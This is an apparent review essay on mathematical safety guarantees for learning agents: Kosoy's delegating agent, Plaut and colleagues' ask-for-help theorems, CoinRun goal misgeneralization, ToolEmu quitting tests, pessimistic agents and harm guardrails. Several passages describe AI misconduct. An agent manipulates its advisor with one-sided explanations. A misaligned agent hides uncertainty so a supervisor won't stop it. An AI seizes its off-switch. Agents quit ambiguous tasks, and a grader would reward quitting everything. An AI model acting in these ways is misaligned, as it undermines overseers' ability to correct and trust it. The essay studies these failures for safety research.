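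$$C\left(N\eta + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{x}{\eta}} + \left(|A|+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\frac{x}{\eta^2}\right)$$

The first term is the risk of deleting the true hypothesis, the second is the long-term loss from recoverable errors, and the other two are the loss from learning. A smaller $\eta$ lowers the risk but increases the loss from learning, and longer intervals lower the second term but also increase the loss from learning. The terms balance when $\eta$ shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows at the inverse rate, which produces the fourth root. The operator therefore has to choose the horizon in advance. Kosoy multiplies the bound by $N$ to cover the worst hypothesis instead of the average one.

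### A worked example

Take $C$ as 1, with ten hypotheses, ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 10$. Then

$$\Xi = \left(10^6 \times 2.303 \times 20 \times 11\right)^{1/4} \approx 150$$

Since normalised regret cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous for horizons shorter than about 500 million steps. It falls below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about $5\times10^{12}$ steps, or 160,000 years at one action per second. Each halving of the bound multiplies the required horizon by 16. With a hundred hypotheses instead of ten, a bound of 0.1 requires a horizon of about $10^{19}$ steps.

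At the horizon of $5\times10^{12}$ steps, the second inequality allows a 20% chance of more than 8.4 million delegations. That is only about one step in 600,000, but if each delegation took the advisor a minute, 8.4 million would take 70 years of full-time work.

With these numbers, the worst-case bound gives no useful assurance about any system that people will run. The numbers don't predict how the agent would perform, because an upper bound can be far above the actual regret. In Kosoy's two-environment example, the agent has zero regret after a single delegation. The same formula, with $N=2$, $\bar t=0$ and an advisor who always takes the right action, guarantees a regret below 0.1 only after 1.3 million steps. Part of the excess comes from covering the worst hypothesis. With the same rough constants, the average regret over the ten hypotheses falls below 0.1 at about 500 million steps,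 a horizon 10,000 times shorter. Kosoy also expects other bounds to be possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

A normalised regret of 0.1 may also be much worse than it sounds, because an agent that falls into a trap immediately in one run out of ten and behaves perfectly in the other nine can have exactly that regret. Someone who cares mainly about traps could set $\eta$ lower than the balance requires. With $\eta = 10^{-7}$, the average chance of deleting the true hypothesis is below one in a million, whatever the horizon, but the bound on the expected number of delegations rises to roughly 460 million.

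### Who would advise a deployed model

For a language-model agent that works on a company's software, the obvious advisor is the engineer who supervises it. Steven Byrnes points out in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) that the advisor and the AI must have the same actions available and take turns. His example is two parties sharing a keyboard. A coding agent meets this condition because an engineer can type any command that the agent can, but a robot that cooks alongside a person does not meet it in any simple way.

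Coding tools usually ask the engineer to approve a command the model has proposed. Kosoy's advisor chooses an action without seeing a proposal, and that choice is the agent's evidence about what is safe. The theorem does not cover approval, which is weaker evidence because an engineer may approve a plausible command they would never have typed.

Human overseers do not meet the first sanity condition as stated, because it requires that they have exactly zero probability of taking a fatal action in any state. An engineer who made an irreversible mistake once in 100,000 decisions would be very careful, but would still make about 84 such mistakes in the 8.4 million delegations of the worked example. The agent could also repeat these mistakes far more often than the advisor makes them. An action passes the agent's test if the advisor might take it at all, even once in 100,000 turns. If the agent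 is following a false hypothesis under which that action looks best, it will take the action every time. Byrnes gives the example of a person who plays Russian roulette during a delegation and survives, from which the AI should not conclude that it may sign the person up for many more rounds.

Even so, Kosoy's test has an advantage over the KL penalty, which developers often use in reinforcement learning to keep language models close to human behaviour. The penalty discourages a model from moving its output distribution away from that of a base model that predicts text. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Such a predictor averages over its hypotheses, so it gives an action some probability if even one hypothesis allows it. Kosoy's agent acts alone only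 when all its hypotheses allow the action, so uncertainty makes it more cautious. The 2025 paper proposes a similar principle for language models, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The second sanity condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because it applies to single actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a plan of twenty optimal actions could have a probability as low as $10^{-20}$ under the advisor's own policy, and the agent could still carry it out. This lets the agent outperform its advisor, but it also lets the agent bring about situations that the advisor would never have created, and the advisor must be sane in those too. One critic asked Kosoy about an AI that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates to someone who does not understand reactors. Kosoy answered that the advisor could keep a diary and act on complicated plans only after explaining them in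 it. Because the agent is limited to what the advisor might do, it would then have to write explanations that the advisor could have written. Kosoy accepts that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could record every argument for a plan and none against it.

### When the agent can change its advisor

In the 2019 theorem, the advisor follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. The agent may be unsure of the rule but cannot change it. Real overseers get tired, come to trust a system that has worked well, and believe false reports. For the theorem to apply to them, the state would have to include all of this, and the advisor would have to remain sane in every such state, including those in which the agent has deceived the advisor.

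*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* relaxes this requirement by allowing a set of corrupt states in which the advisor's behaviour becomes arbitrary. Kosoy treats corruption as a trap. The designer rewrites each hypothesis so that a corrupt state gives zero reward forever, and the agent then avoids it like any other trap, provided that an uncorrupted advisor never takes an action that leads there. This works well when corruption is a single event, such as an attacker seizing the reward channel, but less well when it is gradual. If an overseer who approves 200 requests a day reads each one a little less carefully than the last, no single step is a trap. Kosoy agrees that real corruption is a matter of degree and calls the model extremely simplified.

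A later proposal, Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, allows for an advisor who might make a fatal mistake. It requires only that an AI not make things worse, by the user's own standards, than if the user had worked alone. In the protocol that Byrnes describes, the user keeps reporting how likely the task is to succeed or fail over the next hour, the next day and so on. The AI learns to predict both the user's actions and these reports. It then samples several actions the user might take in the next hour and carries out the one it predicts will lead to the most hopeful report. If the user alone has at most a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, choosing among five samples raises the limit to 5%. The AI takes over only if the expected gain outweighs the added risk.

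The 5% limit depends on the user judging near-term dangers correctly. That is a weaker assumption than perfect safety and much easier to check, since an evaluator can compare a forecast for the next hour with what happened. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised another danger, that over many rounds the AI might steer towards its own ends through steps that each look human. According to the commenter, Kosoy replied that the protocol avoids this problem of repetition because it relies on the user's assessments to measure success.

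By 2023 Kosoy had come to favour a more ambitious design. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the Hippocratic principle as a weak form of corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown, and expresses pessimism about building on corrigibility. Its preferred protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, has no advisor who demonstrates safe actions. The AI would identify its user within its model of the world, infer what the user values and pursue that, without having to make its plans understandable to people. It would rely only on the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing them. This addresses the problem of an altered advisor more directly than corrupt states do. But the protocol is still informal, and Kosoy expects traps to make its success depend on how closely the AI's initial beliefs match the user's. *Mathematical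 theory of bounded learning agents*, a grant application for Kosoy's research group, lists the protocol as one candidate.

### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes admires this work but doubts that a regret bound can settle whether an advanced AI is safe. As he understands the strategy, Kosoy chooses an objective that an AI can score well on only by behaving safely, and then proves that the AI scores well. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly, so the proof rules that out without mentioning off-switches. Byrnes feels as if corrigibility "got magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy replied that proofs in cryptography work the same way. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack within its assumptions without listing the attacks.

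The analogy is logically fair, but the assumptions deserve different degrees of confidence. Cryptographers trust theirs because many people have tried for years to break them. The assumption that an advisor never takes a fatal action does not hold for a tired engineer, which may be why Kosoy has moved on to weaker assumptions. A commenter remarked that Kosoy's schemes assume that humans have many convenient properties and then drop those assumptions one at a time, and Kosoy agreed that this was the method.

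Byrnes's more specific objection concerns the list of hypotheses. To predict the results of a new idea, an AI must first have the idea, and he argues that it can't get there by adjusting the probabilities on a list. It has to try out lines of thought, learn which ones are useful, set itself subgoals and plan how to reach them. Such a system might find it useful to disable its off-switch even while it is only trying to understand something. Delegation restricts the agent's outputs to those a human might produce, but not the thinking that leads to them. Byrnes expects that nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without first solving the problems that the bound was meant to bypass.

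Kosoy agreed that this kind of learning matters and was already trying to formalise it, with agents that choose which computations to run and learn from the results. In Kosoy's view, the danger Byrnes describes also appears within the Bayesian picture, as a malign hypothesis that predicts well until a false prediction would do the most harm. A delegating agent has some protection. If another hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the proposed action, the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice counts against the malign hypothesis. This protection works only if the agent applies the test, and a network trained by gradient descent has no explicit list of hypotheses to apply it to.

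Kosoy answers that regret bounds are a standard for judging any kind of algorithm, including one that keeps no list. Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, has regret that vanishes at long horizons relative to some natural prior. But Kosoy adds that nobody can yet describe the prior for deep reinforcement learning or say how fast the regret shrinks. For a language model, then, there is no value of $N$ or $\bar t$ to put into the formula.

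## Asking for help without a list of possible worlds

Kosoy's delegating agent needs a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must describe the world exactly. Nobody can write such a list for a hospital or a company's network. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list with the assumption that an action a trusted mentor showed the agent in one situation is almost as safe in another that closely resembles it. The agent asks the mentor for help when its current situation isn't close enough to any it has asked about before.

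### The product of payoffs

At each of $T$ steps the agent observes an input $x_t$, which describes its situation. It then either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps, and regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

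$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

The product shows why sublinear regret is too weak a target. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at every step has a tiny average loss, yet its chance of surviving a million steps is 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning regret that shrinks as the planned run gets longer, not as a run proceeds. The designer sets the agent's parameters for the planned number of steps, so an agent built for a longer run tolerates less unfamiliarity from the start.

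The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions.

Regret is measured against the mentor, so the guarantee is empty if the mentor is careless. Suppose the mentor is an engineer who makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 decisions. The engineer's chance of surviving a million decisions is about 0.005%, so no agent's regret can exceed that, however recklessly it acts. The bound is informative only if the mentor's error rate is well below one in $T$. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications without a nearly perfect mentor are perhaps better avoided. They also prove the same bound for the sum of the payoff differences, which limits the risk the agent adds even when the mentor is imperfect.

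### Why a few questions are not enough

The similarity assumption, called local generalization, requires that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent, in situation $x$, copies what the mentor did in $x'$. If $L$ is 1 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, copying lowers that chance by at most one percentage point.

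This assumption alone does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm makes a sublinear number of queries, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to. The result holds even if each input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

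The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a query in one section reveals nothing about any other. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization permits. With 10,000 sections and $L=1$, that maximum risk is 1 in 20,000. If the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

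Asking more questions does not help if their number remains sublinear in $T$, because the adversary can use more sections. The number of sections must grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than $T$. With as many sections as steps, each error would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

### Hedge with a distance check

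The adversary wins because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive theorem rules this out by giving the agent a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must satisfy one of two conditions:

- it has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions, and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region;
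- it has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity that lets an adversary choose the inputs freely.

Either way, the agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds, but it still needs a list of possible mentors, which may be infinite. The theorem therefore assumes realizability for the mentor instead of the environment.

The agent runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At each step, with a small probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise it draws a policy at random according to the weights. It then searches its stored answers for the most similar input at which the mentor took the action this policy proposes. If the distance to that input exceeds $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the input, the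 agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of wrong actions to order $T\varepsilon$. The distance check limits the cost of each one to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$, because the mentor took the same action at a nearby input. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order $T\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$, if one ignores constants and logarithms. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers regret but makes the agent ask more often. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, which gives

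$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}, \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

Total regret goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

### The price of dimensions

How fast they go to zero depends on $n$. The figures below again omit constants and logarithms, and include the formulas' values for a run of a billion steps, or 32 years at one step per second.

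| Input dimensions | Steps until the regret factor is 0.01 | Regret factor at a billion steps | Share of steps with a query at a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^6$ | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | $10^{42}$ | 0.37 | 61% |
| 4,096 | $10^{16{,}386}$ | 0.997 | 99.9% |

The last row is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model that represents each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. An agent that asks for help on 99.9% of its steps does very little on its own. Even at 50 dimensions, reaching a regret factor of 0.01 would take $10^{202}$ steps.

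These figures may be too pessimistic for a real system. Local generalization has to hold for only one encoding of the agent's situation, which could have far fewer dimensions than the encoding the network uses. The agent does not need to know that encoding, only how far the present input is from the nearest relevant answer. In a second paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of examples in advance, so that it does not have to cover the whole space with questions.

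Plaut and colleagues also use this freedom to choose an encoding to defend the similarity assumption. In their example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding by size would violate local generalization, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The same could be said of two shell commands that differ by a single space. This defence is logically sound, but a distance measure that places the dangerous command far from the harmless one already contains much of what the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor. The assumption is also hard to drop. If any deviation from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which they show is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

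### High reward in environments with traps

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful, for instance if its mentor does nothing, so the second paper adds ordinary rewards. The agent acts in an MDP with traps and infinitely many states, starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same initial state. This definition counts the loss from falling into a trap, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has a regret of $T-1$.

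The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. It starts from any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when it sees the right answer after every step. The new version asks on a random $k$ of the $T$ steps, on average, and learns only from those. If the original has regret $R(k)$ over $k$ steps, the new version has at most $(T/k)\,R(k)$ over $T$ steps.
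2. Adding the distance check makes each remaining error cheap, which yields an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. That algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its shortfall is at most $T+1$ times its regret in the catastrophe problem, so if the latter goes to zero, the shortfall is sublinear.

The last reduction is surprising because staying alive in a given environment does not usually bring high reward. It works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so the same behaviour must satisfy the guarantee for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. The analyst can therefore pick a payoff function that measures how far the agent drifts from the states the mentor would have reached. Small regret for that function means that the agent reaches about the same states as the mentor and takes almost the same actions there.

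Regret and the number of queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions $n$ is large. With ten dimensions, reducing the average loss to 0.01 per step takes about $10^{44}$ steps. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko reached the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable. The slow rate therefore comes from the number of dimensions, and traps do not worsen it once a mentor is available.

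Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one covers agents that never meet the same state twice, but it guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor, while Kosoy's agent can outperform a merely sane advisor. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for use. It must build a finite approximation of the policy class, which takes a great deal of computation, and measure distances perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

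### A coin in the wrong place

Experiments with a video game called CoinRun show how far existing detectors fall short of that. The player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which during training is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the game to show that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent still dodges enemies and clears gaps, but it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. More varied training can fix this error, but the developer has to know beforehand which feature to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

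Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, instead let the agent ask an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They compared several rules for when to ask, using 1,000 levels for each experiment. Five rules measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Two more used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detection method, on the game's image or the agent's internal representation of it. Every rule did better than never asking, but an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. An agent using the uncertainty rules mostly asked when it reached the far wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

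To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask for help. They trained these directly on the test levels, which no developer could do for real unfamiliar situations. The policy that received the game's image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all, since during training the agent could collect every reward by heading for the wall. If so, a level with a misplaced coin is almost no distance, in the theorem's terms, from a familiar one, and a distance check on that representation would never trigger a request for help.

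Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in which the expert, once asked, keeps control for the rest of the level. The baseline asked at random at the start of a level. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble method did not beat it, but two simple rules did. One asks when the probability of the agent's preferred action falls below a threshold. The other, which did best, asks with a fixed probability at each step, like the random rule that did so well in 2024. Asking at each step helps because an agent still wandering after a long time has probably gone wrong, and by then it is likely to have asked. Plaut cautions that this works only because touching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal deleted a customer's records, asking for help afterwards would be too late.

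The difficulty extends beyond one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and all performed substantially worse than the best achievable policy.

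### Language-model agents that quit

A language model may have more information about its own uncertainty than the CoinRun agent does. Plaut reports tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability a model gave its chosen answer did not match how often such answers were right. That probability still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it helped more in more capable models.

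Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents built on such models can recognise risky tasks and stop. They used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Its 144 tasks come from well-meaning users who leave out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a certain note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with the usual prompt assumed the first was correct and sent the money. When the prompt included detailed instructions on quitting, the agent stopped and asked the user which address to use.

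A colleague who did not know the benchmark wrote those instructions. They require the agent to quit if, for example, it cannot rule out negative consequences for any available action. Across 12 models they raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average and the six open-weight ones only about 0.15. Four of the models, all since superseded, show how much the results varied:

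| Model | Safety, usual prompt | Safety, quit instructions | Helpfulness, usual prompt | Helpfulness, quit instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The safety gains come partly from how safety is scored. The evaluator, another language model, gives 3, the top score, to an agent that makes no risky tool calls, so an agent that quit every task at once would get the top score. The helpfulness scores are more informative. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned almost three quarters of its tasks and was rated about as helpful as before, which suggests, as Bonagiri and colleagues argue, that it mostly gave up tasks it would have handled badly. But every ToolEmu task is ambiguous by design, so the experiment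 can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon an ordinary task. Plaut adds that the study did not include a prompt that urges caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a regret bound for an agent that can quit. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy, which may do enormous damage in unfamiliar states, or takes a safe option with zero reward. It explores outwards from familiar states and always takes the safe option when far from them. If the states are i.i.d. and rewards change only gradually with distance, its regret is sublinear even without a mentor. The ToolEmu agents have no such guarantee because they decide to quit by their own judgement, not by a measured distance.

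### Agents that would rather not ask

This approach relies on the agent's own judgement, but an agent with goals of its own would have reason to hide its uncertainty and avoid asking, since a supervisor might stop it. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably do this, but intends asking for help to be part of the training that aligns an agent, which may continue after release, and not a way to catch a misaligned agent in use. Developers should make the agent uncertain about its true objective. It then has a reason to ask, because it can learn from the answers what to pursue.

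Plaut offers the theorems as an example of such a design, and in one respect they answer the objection completely. A fixed rule makes their agent ask whenever the distance is too large, so it cannot decide to keep quiet. But in a language-model agent, the network that decides whether to ask is the same one whose goals are in doubt, so Plaut's reply works only if training has made that network uncertain. Training can fail to do this without any deceit, as it did with the CoinRun agent, which had learned the wrong goal and passed the coin without hesitation. A developer could move the rule out of the network and into separate software that compares each situation with earlier ones and calls a person when they differ too much. The agent could not then refuse to ask, but the software would need a better detector of unfamiliar situations than any tested on CoinRun.

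## Agents whose hypotheses leave out the real world

Kosoy's delegating agent needs the true environment on its list of hypotheses, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues needs the true mentor in its class of policies. Lengthening the list does not always meet such realizability assumptions. Hutter's AIXI goes furthest, with every computable environment on its list, but that list leaves out worlds that contain other agents like AIXI, and AIXI has no regret bound.

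### What a longer list cannot fix

AIXI's list includes both of Hutter's heaven and hell environments, so traps alone rule out a regret bound.

Excluding traps by assumption does not produce a useful bound either. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, $D$ the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other, and $T$ the horizon. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses its password environment to show that no bound like $KD\sqrt{T}$, which would tie regret to how much the agent has to learn, is possible. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, and every other state gives none. $K$ and $D$ are only of order $n$, but finding the password takes on the order of $2^n$ attempts.

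For a 40-bit password, a 100-bit description and a trillion keystrokes, the hoped-for bound on regret is about 4 billion. But the agent can try only 25 billion of the 1.1 trillion passwords in a trillion keystrokes, so it has about a 2% chance of success and its expected regret is close to a trillion. Any formula that multiplies fixed powers of $K$ and $D$ by $T$ raised to a power below one fails in the same way once the password is long enough.

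These two obstacles exist even when the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and often they can't include it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI. Agents that people can build have a similar problem. They must be able to simulate their hypotheses to plan with them, so each hypothesis has to be simpler than the agent, but the real world contains people, companies and other AI systems and is more complex than the agent.

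Researchers call this the grain-of-truth problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. Suppose Alice considers every strategy for Bob that depends on the last ten rounds. To find out which one he uses, she has to keep statistics from thousands of rounds, so her own strategy depends on far more than ten. If Bob learns in the same way, neither player's strategy is in the class the other considers. Adding strategies with longer memories to each class doesn't solve the problem, because learning them takes an even longer memory. A language model that negotiates with copies of itself faces the same problem.

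Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a hypothesis class that includes the agents that learn with it. They gave every agent a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. But there are many such oracles, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the solution works only if all agents use the same one, as though a central authority had designed the agents. Kosoy and Pathak still regard the problem as open.

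### Confident and wrong

A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false can still become confident in one of them. Suppose a company lets an agent install software updates. Nine updates in ten are minor, and 1% of these destroy data. The rest are major, and half of these destroy data. The agent can see which kind each update is, but each of its two hypotheses assigns the same risk to both kinds. Under one hypothesis, 5% of all updates destroy data, and under the other, 20% do. The agent starts with equal confidence in each.

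| | Failure rate, minor updates | Failure rate, major updates | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% hypothesis | 5% | 5% | 0.105 |
| 20% hypothesis | 20% | 20% | 0.185 |

The last column shows the average evidence per update against each hypothesis, relative to the truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that when the truth is missing, the agent's beliefs converge on the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy. Here the gap is 0.08 per update. After 100 updates, the odds in favour of the 5% hypothesis are typically $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1. After 1,000 updates, they exceed $10^{34}$ to 1.

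Suppose a successful update is worth 1 and a failed one is worth -10. When the next major update arrives, the agent expects to gain $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ and installs it. The true expected value is $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$. Under the 20% hypothesis, the agent would have expected a loss and not installed the update, but the data have reduced that hypothesis's probability to almost zero.

A person looking at the first 100 results would probably notice that about five of the ten major updates had failed. The agent has the same data, but none of its hypotheses can express the pattern, so it attributes each failure to chance. A designer who knew about the pattern could add a hypothesis that separates the two kinds of update, but in a richer environment, nobody knows in advance which distinctions the agent's hypotheses leave out.

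### A pessimist with a mentor

One response is to plan for the worst case among several plausible hypotheses instead of trusting the most probable one. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove guarantees for an agent that does this, assuming the true environment is among its hypotheses. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

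Such an agent would rarely explore, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate of reward by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts when the agent's worst-case estimate is zero for every option.

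The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not happened before, for instance some particular catastrophe. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even know about it, but a program must be able to recognise it within a set limit on computation. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior probability. Then

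$$\Pr[\text{the agent ever takes the action that first causes } E] \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can lower its probability relative to the true model's. While $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent keeps, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and calls the mentor if there is none. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero, though they do not say how fast.

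The bound requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that each additional bit of description halves a model's prior probability and that $E$ takes 20 bits to specify. Then the prior of $\mu_E$ is about a millionth of the true model's. Even if the agent were already almost sure of the true model, limiting the risk to 1% would require $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. The true model's prior is normally tiny too, but Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone for a long initial period, after which the agent would assign the true model a much higher probability.

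The theorem also allows an agent to bring an event within one step of happening and leave the last step to a mentor who is behaving normally, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who suspects a bias will therefore become 99% certain of it, which would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone. Suppose the event $E$ is the observer reaching this certainty. By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that completes the evidence, so the mentor must make it. If $E$ were a catastrophe, the agent's part in it would not violate the theorem's guarantee.

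Cohen and Hutter consider the realizability assumption harmless if the agent's class is large enough, and propose a class at least as large as AIXI's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disputes this for AIXI's class, which excludes worlds with other AIXIs in them. The agent is also intractable unless its class is very simple, and a simple class is likely to omit the truth. If the class omits the truth, it contains no $\mu_E$ to keep the agent away from $E$. In the update example, an agent with $\beta = 0.999$ drops the 20% hypothesis after about 90 updates and installs everything from then on.

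### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same caution to a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the risk.

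Members with absurd theories would then block everything, so the guardrail listens only to plausible theories. It ranks the theories by probability given the data, and counts one as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

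$$P(\text{harm under } \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm under } \tau)$$

The data need not be i.i.d., so the agent's own actions may influence the data the guardrail receives. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for i.i.d. data, which uses a single theory chosen because it is probable and predicts a high risk of harm. This theory eventually gives a valid bound, but they do not say how much data that takes.

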